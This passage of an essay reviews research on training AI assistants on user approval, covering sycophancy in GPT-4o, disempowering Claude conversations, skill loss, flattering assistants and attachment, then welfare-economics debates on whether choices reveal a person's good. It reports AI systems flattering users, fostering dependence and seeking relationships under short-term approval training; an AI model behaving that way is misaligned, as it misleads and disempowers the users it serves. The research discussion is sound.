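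This episode concerns training on approval, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so isolating the effect of the ratings would require comparing two models that differed only in that signal. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said more simply that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and OpenAI calls its later explanation an "early assessment". It still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the episode is a reason to limit the weight of approval rather than ignore it.

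### What users give a thumbs-up

In a much larger study of what users approve of, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, lead them to adopt moral judgments that weren't their own, or get them to act against their values. For example, a woman might send a man she is dating only messages she asked Claude to write, without changing them.

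Sharma and colleagues call this "disempowerment potential" because they usually couldn't see what happened after a conversation. They used another Claude model to classify the conversations and checked a sample against human judgments. Severe potential was rare, occurring in about one conversation in 1,300 for false beliefs, one in 2,100 for borrowed judgments, and one in 6,000 for actions against the user's values. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of at least one kind.

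To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers analysed more than 500,000 others that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs-up ratings, compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, of any of the three kinds | Higher |
| Signs that the user had actually adopted false beliefs | Higher |
| Signs that the user had actually adopted judgments that weren't her own | Lower |
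| Signs that the user had actually acted against her values | Lower |

The low ratings in the last two rows partly result from the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. Someone who writes "it wasn't me" about a message she sent is unlikely to give the conversation a thumbs-up. But the table suggests that ratings depend on what people know when they give them. The woman may like a message when she reads it and regret it when the man stops replying. Most users who had adopted false beliefs showed no sign of regret, so they had no reason to rate the conversation poorly.

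The study can't show that these conversations earned approval *because* they were disempowering. Users rated whole conversations, and we don't know how they would have rated different replies. Anthropic notes in its summary that people who leave ratings may be unusual, and that they tend to rate conversations that were especially good or bad. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that people may really want to hand over some decisions. For example, a man who asks for help with a difficult letter to his landlord may be right to send the assistant's draft as it is.

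Disempowerment also differs from losing contribution, recognition or competence. Sharma and colleagues don't count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless it affects how accurately people see the world or how well they can act on their values. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. If an assistant did all of a joiner's designs and he forgot how to draw one, he would have lost some competence but might not count as disempowered.

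The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the year. We would expect a rise like this if developers' training had made the problem worse, but different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. A change of topic doesn't fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within the riskiest topics. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

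### Does a reward model favour these answers?

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model directly. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that might lead an assistant to take over the user's judgment, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. They then generated 32 answers to each and had a reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, pick the best of several. The more answers the model can choose from, the more its scoring affects the result.

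Suppose 40% of the possible answers to a woman's question tell her to leave her husband, and the rest help her think it through. A reward model picks one of four answers drawn at random. If it always ranks answers that tell her to leave below the others, it will pick one only when all four tell her to leave, which happens 0.4⁴ = 2.6% of the time. If it always ranks them above the others, it will pick one 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% of the time. If it ranks both kinds equally, the figure stays at 40%, however many answers it picks from.

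With the real reward model, choosing from more answers did not substantially change the share that took over the user's judgment. This is better than we might have feared from the thumbs-up data, probably because the model wasn't trained on raw approval alone. But this reward model also couldn't be relied on to remove such answers.

This test bears more directly on training than the ratings do, though it only involved selecting among answers, not training an assistant. The conversations were artificial, and the AI grader sometimes classified answers differently for no apparent reason. The average could also be flat because the reward model favoured disempowering answers on some prompts and rejected them on others.

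### Finishing a task without learning how

The evidence on competence is more direct, because researchers can remove the assistant and test what people have learned. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly decided which programmers could use AI while learning Trio, an unfamiliar library for the programming language Python. InfoQ (2026) describes the participants as 52 mostly junior engineers who had used Python weekly for at least a year. They did two coding tasks with Trio and then took a quiz.

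Engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. Anthropic likens the difference to nearly two letter grades. If the scores followed a bell curve, a typical engineer without AI did better than about three-quarters of those with it. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could easily be due to chance.

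The Decoder reports that the engineers without AI ran into more errors, which apparently helped them understand how the library worked. This recalls the physics students who took their struggle to solve problems as a sign that they weren't learning. If people dislike errors that teach them something, they will tend to approve of an assistant that prevents those errors.

Because the assignment was random, we can conclude that access to AI reduced what these engineers learned in a short session. The experiment didn't show that they preferred having it, nor did it compare assistants trained in different ways. Engineers who asked the AI to explain concepts learned more than those who relied on it in other ways, but they chose how to use it, so they may already have been keener to learn.

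*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani and colleagues, reports a larger experiment that compared two kinds of AI help among nearly a thousand maths pupils at a Turkish high school. PsyPost dates the trial to autumn 2023 and says it covered four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms. Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input and, as Knowledge at Wharton explains, gave hints instead of answers. The rest had only their notes and textbooks. Later, all the pupils had to work without AI.

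| Pupils practised with | Results during practice, compared with pupils who had no AI | Results later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | Most of the harm avoided |

Pupils with GPT Tutor did better than those with GPT Base both during practice and afterwards, so the practice results rank the two programs correctly. But they lead to the wrong conclusion about whether pupils should have used GPT Base at all. Reward models trained on comparisons have a similar limit.

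Pupils tended to use GPT Base as a "crutch". A company that trained an assistant on data from these pupils would conclude from their requests that they wanted answers, and from their practice marks that the answers were working. Both programs used GPT-4, which was much weaker than today's models. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but pupils who copied its answers would still not be practising.

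Some AI tutors do improve learning. In a randomised trial at Harvard, which Gregory Kestin and colleagues published in 2025, 194 physics students had one lesson from an AI tutor at home and another in an active-learning class. They learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. They also felt more engaged and motivated with the tutor, so in this case students preferred what was better for them. All three experiments are consistent with the idea that people learn when they do the thinking themselves, with or without AI.

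People could also notice that they are learning and still prefer something else. Suppose a man practises for a debate with two chatbots, one that agrees with him and one that challenges him. He might enjoy the first more but think he learned more from the second. A reward model trained on his answer to "Which did you prefer?" would favour the agreeable chatbot, while one trained on his answer to "Which taught you more?" would favour the challenging one. Even the second answer wouldn't prove he had become a better debater, since he could be wrong about how much he had learned.

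Flattery may also make people overestimate their skills. A preprint covered by PsyPost found that sycophantic chatbots inflate people's belief that they are better than average. A pianist who thinks she already plays beautifully has less reason to practise, and may enjoy the compliment more than a correction.

### Flattery and making up

Recognition is more complicated, because an assistant can give people something that feels like it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared the replies of 11 AI models with those of people, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often on average. Given 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

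The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person an assistant that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour.

| Participants' answers, from 1 to 7 | Effect of the flattering assistant, compared with the critical one |
|---|---|
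| How much they felt in the right | +1.03 |
| How willing they were to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| How good they thought the replies were | +0.46 |
| How much they trusted the assistant's integrity | +0.45 |
| How likely they were to use it again | +0.61 |

People preferred the flattering assistant, which made them less willing to make peace. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less, but it influenced them just as much.

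The random assignment supports a causal claim about people's intentions, but we don't know whether anyone actually reconciled. The study also had no neutral assistant for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise rather than flattery making them less willing. Some participants may also have been in the right. If a woman's brother borrowed £500 and lied about it, an assistant that persuaded her to apologise would not obviously have helped her.

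In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in situations where forum members had judged the person to be wrong. Flattery reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 28% and 21%, compared with 10% in the live conversations. This makes it harder to dismiss the findings on the grounds that participants were right not to apologise.

These experiments measured willingness to repair a relationship, not recognition itself, but the two are plausibly connected. If a man refuses to apologise to a colleague because an assistant keeps telling him he did nothing wrong, he may lose the colleague's respect. The assistant's praise would feel like recognition while depriving him of some real recognition. He would still rate the praise highly, because he wouldn't know what the colleague might have thought of him had he apologised.

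Cheng and colleagues think that training on users' satisfaction has probably already made assistants more sycophantic. The GPT-4o episode makes this plausible, but their experiments show only that people approve of flattery that may be bad for them. To show an effect of training, the researchers would have had to compare models trained with more and less weight on approval. Sycophancy also isn't necessarily increasing. Anthropic says that it has declined from one generation of its models to the next, although it hasn't disappeared, so a company can evidently make its assistant less flattering even if users like flattery.

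### Liking an assistant less and missing it more

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied whether people still like an assistant after a month, which a single conversation can't show. They recruited 3,534 British adults and made five versions of an AI model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adjusting the numbers in its internal calculations. The warmer versions joked, talked about their feelings and tried to build a relationship with the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 people to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The others had only one conversation.

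At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. But people had also become more attached. Their sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the warm versions, even as they felt less and less understood.

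Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a gap between wanting and liking, like the one Berridge and Robinson found with food and drugs. They estimate that 23% of people showed signs of wanting the assistant more while liking it less. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more developed this pattern.

We shouldn't treat this as evidence of addiction. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the assistant, and someone can be sad that a thing is ending without craving more of it. Growing attachment can also be healthy, since old friends may be less exciting than new ones but matter more. Kirk and colleagues answer that people should feel better understood as a friendship deepens, and people here didn't.

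Over four weeks, the warm versions also had no detectable effect, on average, on people's emotional health, loneliness or social connection. The study therefore didn't show that a friendly assistant makes up for missing company, as some people hope, or that it drives real company away, as others fear. Some people may still be worse off, such as a widower who chats with an assistant instead of ringing his sister, but they wouldn't be typical of the people in this study.

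If a developer asked people to rate only their first conversation, the ratings would overstate how much more engaging they would find a warm assistant than a cold one a month later. The result would also depend on what the developer asked, because people found the two versions equally *helpful* throughout. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 and found more relationship-seeking behaviour in newer ones. They suggest that training on short-term preferences may explain this trend. Their trial supports the claim that such preferences are misleading, but it didn't test whether training on them caused the trend.

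### Asking other people instead

Using an assistant may reduce contact with other people even if the assistant neither flatters its users nor tries to befriend them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants. About half, chosen at random, stopped for fourteen days and the rest for one day. The researchers blocked more than thirty AI services in participants' browsers. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection.

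Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped for two weeks. This small effect would move a person from the middle of the group to a point where about 54% of the others were lonelier. Participants in this group also met more people face to face and felt better supported, without spending noticeably less time on work. Their mood and general wellbeing didn't change detectably.

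Two weeks after the experiment, they were still less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also felt more competent, by 0.18 standard deviations, although there had been no clear difference when the experiment ended. This could be a delayed effect, for example if people had begun to trust their own abilities again, or it could come from chance differences in who answered the later survey. It is therefore weaker evidence about competence than the quiz or the maths results.

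These people had chosen to use ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day, which suggests they found it worthwhile. But the researchers accepted only people who were willing to stop for $40 a week, which excluded anyone who valued AI more than that. The participants also knew which group they were in, and those who stopped for two weeks may have made an effort to see people. One in five didn't complete the final survey, and more people dropped out of the comparison group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for this.

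With these reservations, the experiment supports a causal claim about going without AI, but it didn't test training on approval. An assistant trained only on correct answers might reduce contact with other people just as much, because users would have even less reason to ask anyone else.

When asked how their social lives had changed, 42% of people in the two-week group reported little or no change. About 8%, or roughly 20 people, said they had turned to others for help or company they would normally have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues.

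This may matter for contribution, though that is a further inference. A request for help gives someone else a chance to be useful, so if people take fewer questions to their friends and colleagues, those friends and colleagues may have fewer chances to contribute. Zhao and colleagues studied only the people who asked the questions, so we don't know whether anyone felt more useful when people began asking them questions again.

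People who get fewer requests for help because others use AI may not be worse off. A busy colleague could be glad to have fewer interruptions, and someone who saves an hour by using AI could spend it at the food bank. The chances to help that people lose may also be small, like explaining how to make a pie crust, while the help that matters most to them, such as looking after a sick parent, continues as before. But small requests can be an important part of how a retired man knows that his family still needs him. Like the village pharmacist when a second pharmacy opens, he could lose this without making any choice himself.

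Users' approval wouldn't reflect this loss even if users judged perfectly what was good for themselves. When a woman asks an assistant for her father's pie recipe instead of asking him, and gets a better one, she may be right to give it a thumbs-up. But her father doesn't rate the conversation, and he probably never learns that she had a question.

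## Who may say that a person's choices do not show what is good for them?

When critics think an AI assistant has failed a student by giving her what she asked for, they are claiming to know something about what is good for her that her choices don't show. Philosophers and economists disagree about who, if anyone, is entitled to make such a claim. Developers can't wait for them to agree, because an assistant has to respond somehow when the student asks for help.

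Suppose a nineteen-year-old taking a statistics course asks an assistant for the full answer to every exercise and has never pressed the hint button. She also tells her friends, and sometimes the assistant, that she wants to learn statistics. Should the assistant keep giving her full answers?

### Taking her choice at face value

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer wrote *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011) in reply to colleagues who wanted to correct economic theory with evidence from psychology and neuroscience. They argue that economists build models to predict choices, so a brain scan can't refute a model that makes no claims about the brain. They are just as wary of measuring welfare by anything other than choice. Standard welfare economics takes people's preferences as given. In their view, an economist who looks for a truer measure of a person's good is practising "social activism",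 because he is recommending that the person change her preferences or that someone in authority intervene for her.

On this view, the student prefers full answers and the assistant should provide them. She gives up nothing by making her remark about learning, so it is weak evidence of what she prefers. If she paid £5 for a setting that blocked full answers until the end of term, that would be a choice too, and the assistant should respect it.

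Gul and Pesendorfer have a point, because someone who tells her to use hints is giving her advice and shouldn't present it as a measurement of her welfare. But what she has chosen depends on her beliefs, as it did for the man who bought vitamin pills, so it is harder to identify than it looks. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that economists must refer to people's minds when they describe the options, but argues that they can still treat the preference itself as a pattern in behaviour. Beck's *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024) argues that this defence and other recent ones fail.

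Even if Thoma is right, describing the options as the student sees them changes what we can infer from her choice. She may think that reading a full answer teaches her as much as working one out. If so, she believes she is choosing between learning quickly and learning slowly. Her choice shows that she wants to save time, but not that she would give up learning to do so.

The two shoppers with identical receipts raise a further difficulty, which Botond Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) state more generally. Choices alone can never show which situations make people better off. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept this and reply that economists should therefore only predict choices. A developer can't stop at prediction, because predicting that the student will ask for a full answer doesn't settle whether to give her one.

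### Ranking options by clear choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep choice as the basis of welfare but allow for people choosing differently when the same options look different. They describe each choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*). *X* is the set of options, and *d* is a condition that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect how we judge the result, such as the order of buttons on a screen or the time at which someone decides. If *C*(*X*, *d*) is what she would choose, their rule is:

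*x* is better than *y* if *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*) whenever *X* contains both *x* and *y*

In other words, *x* is better for her than *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available.

Suppose another student can get a full answer, a hint or a page of the textbook. On some days the screen shows all three, and on others the hint is inside a menu.

| Options available | Her choice when the screen shows them all | Her choice when any hint is in the menu |
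|---|---|---|
| Full answer, hint | Hint | Full answer |
| Full answer, textbook page | Full answer | Full answer |
| Hint, textbook page | Hint | Textbook page |
| All three | Hint | Full answer |

She never picks the textbook page when she could have a full answer, so the full answer ranks higher. But she sometimes picks the hint over each of the others and sometimes picks each of them over the hint, so the rule can't rank the hint. Suppose we find out that she never noticed the menu. She didn't know she could have a hint when it was in the menu, so Bernheim and Rangel would discard the choices she made then. In the remaining choices, the hint ranks first, the full answer second and the textbook page last.

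The rule can't produce a circular ranking. If *x* ranked above *y*, *y* above *z*, and *z* above *x*, then whichever she chose from all three would rank below another available option, and under the rule she never chooses such an option. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can rank a pair that theirs leaves unranked without sometimes overruling a choice.

The statistics student always asks for full answers. Under the rule, this means full answers are better for her than hints, whatever she says about learning, unless we have grounds to discard some of her choices.

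Her choices might be less consistent if she could plan ahead. Suppose she turns on a hints-only setting every Sunday morning and turns it off every Wednesday night. Some people would trust the Sunday choice because she makes it calmly, while others would trust the Wednesday choice because she feels how tedious the exercises are only when she is doing them. Bernheim and Rangel think her choices can't settle this. We could ask her which decision should count, but if she answered on a Sunday, her answer would be another Sunday choice. Their rule therefore leaves hints and full answers unranked, and the assistant could offer either without going against her choices.

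### When is a choice a mistake?

Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. These visitors have misunderstood their situation and would choose differently if they noticed the traffic coming from the right, so nobody concludes that they want to be run over.

Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, explains why we can't overrule people just because we disagree with them. He separates direct judgments, about what people want for its own sake, from indirect judgments, about how to get it. In his example, a woman likes bananas more than apples and apples more than pears. She chooses a box of pears over a box of apples because she wrongly remembers that the first box contains bananas. Her indirect judgment about the box is wrong, but her direct judgment about which fruit she likes is not. Bernheim argues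 that behavioural economists have found many errors in indirect judgments and none in direct ones. Where an analyst and a consumer disagree about what makes a good life, he sees no objective reason to prefer the analyst's opinion.

Bernheim calls a choice a mistake only if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options despite the information she had, and that she would have chosen differently had she understood them. The student may meet both conditions. She could take a short quiz without the assistant and find that she can't do the exercises she handed in last week. If she then starts asking for hints instead of full answers, her earlier choices were probably mistakes by her own standards. If she sees her score and still asks for full answers, Bernheim would defer to her.

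The assistant may therefore suggest the quiz, explain how full answers tend to affect learning, and give less weight to choices she made before she knew this. Once she understands, it must not refuse her a full answer. It could do more if she were six. Bernheim and Rangel regard young children's decisions as inherently suspect and would allow other evidence to replace them, such as the choices of similar people who understand their options.

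Cass Sunstein takes a similar position in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*. He proposes a working presumption in favour of people's judgments when those judgments are informed and free of behavioural bias. He also distinguishes "means paternalism" from "ends paternalism". Correcting the student's belief about how people learn concerns means, while telling her to care more about statistics concerns ends.

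In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) doubts that this distinction will satisfy everyone. If we defer to people out of respect for their autonomy, even when they are wrong about what is good for them, it isn't obvious why we should stop deferring when they are wrong about how to get it. This argument is a good reason not to hide full answers from the student, but it seems a weak objection to telling her how she did on a quiz.

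For Hausman, choices are evidence of welfare only if people are also looking after their own interests. The student may ask for full answers because she has to be home by six to cook for her younger brothers. She understands her options, so Bernheim and Rangel would have no reason to discard her choice. But she makes it partly for her brothers' sake, so it is poor evidence of how full answers affect her own life. The assistant should still give her the answer, but its developer shouldn't record her choice as evidence that full answers are good for students.

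### Is there a true preference underneath?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to removing errors from people's choices to find out what they really want. They argue that this approach assumes a perfectly rational person trapped inside a psychological shell, whose preferences economists could recover by correcting for the shell. In their view, nobody has shown that such a person exists.

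In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and typically valued the mug at $3.12. Others were given the mug first and then asked what they would sell it for, and they typically said $7.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or money, so the difference seems irrational. But the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

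In another experiment, workers chose a free snack to eat a week later. They were more likely to choose something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, when they chose in the late afternoon than when they chose at lunchtime. Most of them were probably hungrier in the late afternoon, and hunger draws people's attention to how filling a snack is. According to Thoma, Sugden argues in his later book, *The Community of Advantage* (2018), that the psychology of attention explains both choices equally well. We therefore don't need to suppose that one of them expresses a person's real preference while the other distorts it.

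The same could be true of the student, whose wish to learn may be no truer than her wish to sleep. She thinks about how satisfying it would be to understand statistics when she talks to her friends about the course, but at eleven at night she thinks about going to bed.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a household that picks a more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. But we can't rank an apple and a Mars bar this way, or a free evening and a better grasp of statistics. Their objection therefore applies to anyone who claims to know how the student would weigh her evening against her learning if she were fully rational. Others can still dispute her belief that full answers teach her as much as hints, because that belief is either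 true or false.

Measuring welfare is separate from acting on the measurement. Infante and colleagues report that Hausman, for example, endorses this kind of correction as a way to measure welfare but has serious reservations about using "nudges", small changes in how options look, to steer people.

Sugden thinks Bernheim and Rangel's rule has the same flaw as other attempts to correct choices, because it can rank two options only if people's choices between them don't depend on the situation. Thoma defends the rule by starting from people's desires instead of their preferences. On this account, the student wants to learn, finish early and get good marks, and she combines these desires only when she has to choose. If she combines them differently on Sundays and Wednesdays, her desires may not be precise enough to determine which option is better for her. If so, the rule is right to leave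 the options unranked, and it doesn't need to assume that a rational person inside her has already made up her mind.

This defence seems to work, and it also applies to the mugs. If one person gave both prices, Bernheim and Rangel would conclude only that a mug was worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to her.

### Giving people more options

Sugden would rather not rank outcomes. Under his Opportunity Criterion, people are better off whenever they gain options without losing any. He addresses it to citizens deciding which rules they could all accept, not to a planner who wants to improve their lives.

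An assistant that offers both hints and full answers is therefore better for the student than one that offers only full answers, even if she never asks for a hint. The developer may add a quiz or a mode that teaches step by step, but can't claim to make her better off by removing full answers. The criterion also can't rank an assistant that gives only hints against one that gives only full answers, because neither offers everything the other does.

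This criterion has an advantage for goods that people rarely get to choose. The cleaner who can't afford to leave her job would be better off with a second job offer, and we wouldn't have to infer from her spending what esteem is worth to her. But we can't use the criterion to work out how much better off she would be, or whether she needs the offer more than a shorter journey to work.

More options can also be a burden. In a case that Bernheim and Rangel base loosely on an experiment, a shopper takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, whatever it is, but buys nothing when there are thirty. The extra flavours are a gain by Sugden's criterion. The criterion is also hard to apply to the hints-only setting, which gives the student a new option on Sunday but would take one away on Wednesday if she couldn't switch it off.

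### Wanting less because one has less

Elster, the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have all argued that people who can get very little may come to want very little. Elster compares them to the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Deciding this lets the fox stop minding, though he has learned nothing about the grapes.

Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a labourer at a brick kiln in southern India. The women there carried bricks for less pay than the men, and never got the chance to learn the skilled job of moulding them. Jayamma didn't protest, because she thought this was just how things were. Neither her choices nor her complaints would have shown an economist that she lacked the chance to develop a skill and be recognised for it.

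This is a serious problem for every view that relies on what people choose or say they want. Suppose that after a year of full answers, the statistics student says that she isn't a numbers person and no longer cares about the subject. Her words and her choices now agree, so anyone who looked only for a conflict between them would conclude that things had improved, when she might just have given up.

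Sen and Nussbaum propose to judge people's lives by their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. Nussbaum lists ten that everyone should have, including the use of imagination and thought, and the social conditions for self-respect. Sen prefers to leave the list to public discussion. On either version, the student has lost something if she can no longer learn statistics, whether or not she minds.

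Critics call this paternalistic, because whoever writes the list substitutes her own judgment for other people's. She may also misread them. A woman who accepts low pay because she would lose her job if she complained may still want more, and may understand her situation better than the philosopher. Nussbaum replies that governments should give adults a capability and let them decide whether to use it. The assistant could then start with hints good enough to learn from, but it should still give the student a full answer if she asked again.

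Nussbaum's reply brings her close to Sugden, since both would protect the student's options. They differ over whether some options matter more than others. Nussbaum would care much more about a chance to learn than about a choice of thirty screen colours, and she seems right.

But we can too easily dismiss anyone who disagrees with us by saying they have adapted to a bad situation. It is fairer to give people the missing option for a while and see what they do. If the student spent a month with a good tutor, did well, and still went back to full answers, we would have little reason to attribute her indifference to not having had a tutor.

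### From preferences to the role of an assistant

AI researchers are now having a version of this dispute. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the approach to alignment they call "preferentist", which treats people as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences and aims to make AI systems satisfy those preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and their reasons for acting, so a list of preferences leaves out why someone wants a thing. Citing Sen and Nussbaum, they add that satisfying a person's current preferences may not help her if those preferences have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment. A system that aims to satisfy people's preferences may also learn to manipulate those preferences.

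They propose that developers align each system with standards for its role. A good general assistant, for example, would admit that it might be wrong about what the user wants, and would help her make hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. It would recognise that her values can take priority over what she has just asked for, and it would not manipulate her or help her harm others.

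A good assistant in this sense would take the student's remark about learning seriously. Gul and Pesendorfer would see no reason to ask her about it, but the assistant might say, "You told me you want to learn this. Shall we try the first step together?" If she said no, it would give her the answer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning from preferences works well enough for narrow tasks where people can easily weigh one thing against another, such as buying groceries, planning travel and doing maths homework. The student's case suggests that homework doesn't belong on this list. She can easily weigh correctness against length, but weighing tonight's exercise against what she will be able to do next year is as hard as most decisions about how to live.

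Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, which could include people whom users' choices leave out. A father whose daughter asks an assistant for his pie recipe would have some say, at least in principle. But they admit they can't say definitively what the standards for a good assistant should be.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) call for AI systems that actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They compare current safety research to psychology when it mostly studied mental illness. By flourishing they mean such things as health, meaning, character and close relationships, with room for people and cultures to disagree about what matters.

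They answer the charge of paternalism by letting users decide how much guidance they want. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help her act on her higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals for her. The student could ask for an assistant that makes her do the work, while someone else could choose one that only follows instructions.

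Consent is a sensible safeguard, but it doesn't resolve the earlier difficulties. A remark the student makes to friends doesn't authorise the assistant to guide her. If she turns guidance on every Sunday and off every Wednesday, the assistant still has to decide which instruction to follow. And if she has already stopped caring about statistics, she won't ask for guidance.

A feed raises similar questions. Suppose a woman follows her local food bank but mostly replies to politicians who annoy her.

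| View of her good | What the feed may do |
|---|---|
| Every choice counts | Show her more politicians if she picks them, but respect any limits she sets |
| Clear choices count, except mistakes | Ignore replies to posts she misunderstood, and show either kind of post if her other choices conflict |
| More options are better | Add other ways to sort her feed, without taking any away |
| Some capabilities matter whatever she wants | Make sure she sees that the food bank needs help, and leave the decision to her |
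| Each system should meet standards for its role | Follow rules that users and others affected have agreed, such as not rewarding posts for making people angry |
| People should consent to guidance | Put chances to volunteer first if she has asked for this |

### Whose ideals would developers build in?

Even a well-intentioned developer might impose its own idea of a good life on millions of people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise this danger about a single powerful system that tries to satisfy the preferences of all humanity. Companies have to raise money and obey the governments where they are based, so no company with a realistic chance of building such a system has an incentive to make it impartial. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect a "tyranny of creator values" to be the more likely result.

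Smart and colleagues think that research on value alignment neglects the question of whose values count. Many researchers adopt ready-made ideals such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and seldom check whether their systems meet them. Smart and colleagues also worry that when developers replace human raters with AI models, people may lose ways to contest a system's values. They cite a critic who says that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". A company might, for example, define flourishing in a way that requires a subscription to its product.

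But developers can't avoid the problem by following users' choices. Sunstein and his co-author Richard Thaler make this point with a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The manager has to put something at the front, and she can't give people what they would have chosen anyway, because their choice depends on what she puts there. X's engineers are in the same position when they decide how much a reply should count, and so is a developer who decides whether a student sees the hint or the full answer first.

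Infante and colleagues note that Sunstein and Thaler also want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". If the customers have no settled preferences, it is unclear which judgments the cafeteria manager should respect. The cafeteria example shows that she can't avoid influencing what they choose, but it doesn't show that she knows what is good for them.

It therefore matters how easily people can see and undo what a developer has decided for them. If the assistant offers the student a hint, explains why, and gives her the full answer when she asks again, she can overrule the developer in a few seconds. She can't do that if the assistant gives her vaguer answers without telling her, because the developer thinks she ought to struggle.

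## Which other signals could capture the missing goods?

A developer who lets the statistics student get a full answer instead of a hint still has to decide whether to offer hints first, and can't decide that from her requests for full answers. The developer could also ask her whether an answer was worth her time, show her its consequences before she rates it, let her write down what she wants, or test her on statistics a month later. Companies and researchers have tried versions of all these methods. The methods can reveal things that clicks and comparisons miss, but software trained on a new signal may learn to produce the signal without the good it is meant to measure.

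### Asking whether it was worth the time

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Five of them were already asking users about individual posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" A platform shows the question to a small random sample of users and trains a model to predict the answers. It then adds the prediction to the ranking score, so the answers also affect the feeds of people who never see a survey.

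Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses surveys to recommend short videos. Facebook asks randomly chosen users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just watched matches their interests. It converts the answers to yes or no and trains a small model on them. When Facebook's earlier rules identified a video as matching a user's interests, they were right 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the new model. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8%, and engagement rose by 5.2%.

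Surveys can therefore correct some of the errors in engagement data. Meta has found that some users like a post and then ask to see less of the same. But the new model still depends on behaviour, because its inputs include the platform's existing predictions of what each user will do. The two shoppers with identical receipts would answer a survey differently, but a model given only their receipts would have to predict the same answer for both. From survey answers, it could estimate how much people with such receipts value something on average, which receipts alone could never show, but it couldn't identify which of the two shoppers cares about it.

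The predictions are also rough. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with users' real answers. If predictions and answers were both yes or no, and each split evenly, a model with that correlation would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

Few people answer surveys, and those who do may be unusual. Suppose 10% of daily users reply to a survey but only 2% of occasional users do. The platform can correct for this by giving each occasional user's answer five times the weight. Meta makes a correction of this kind. It works if the occasional users who reply are like those who don't. If only the contented ones reply, their answers get five times the weight and the views of the discontented are still missing.

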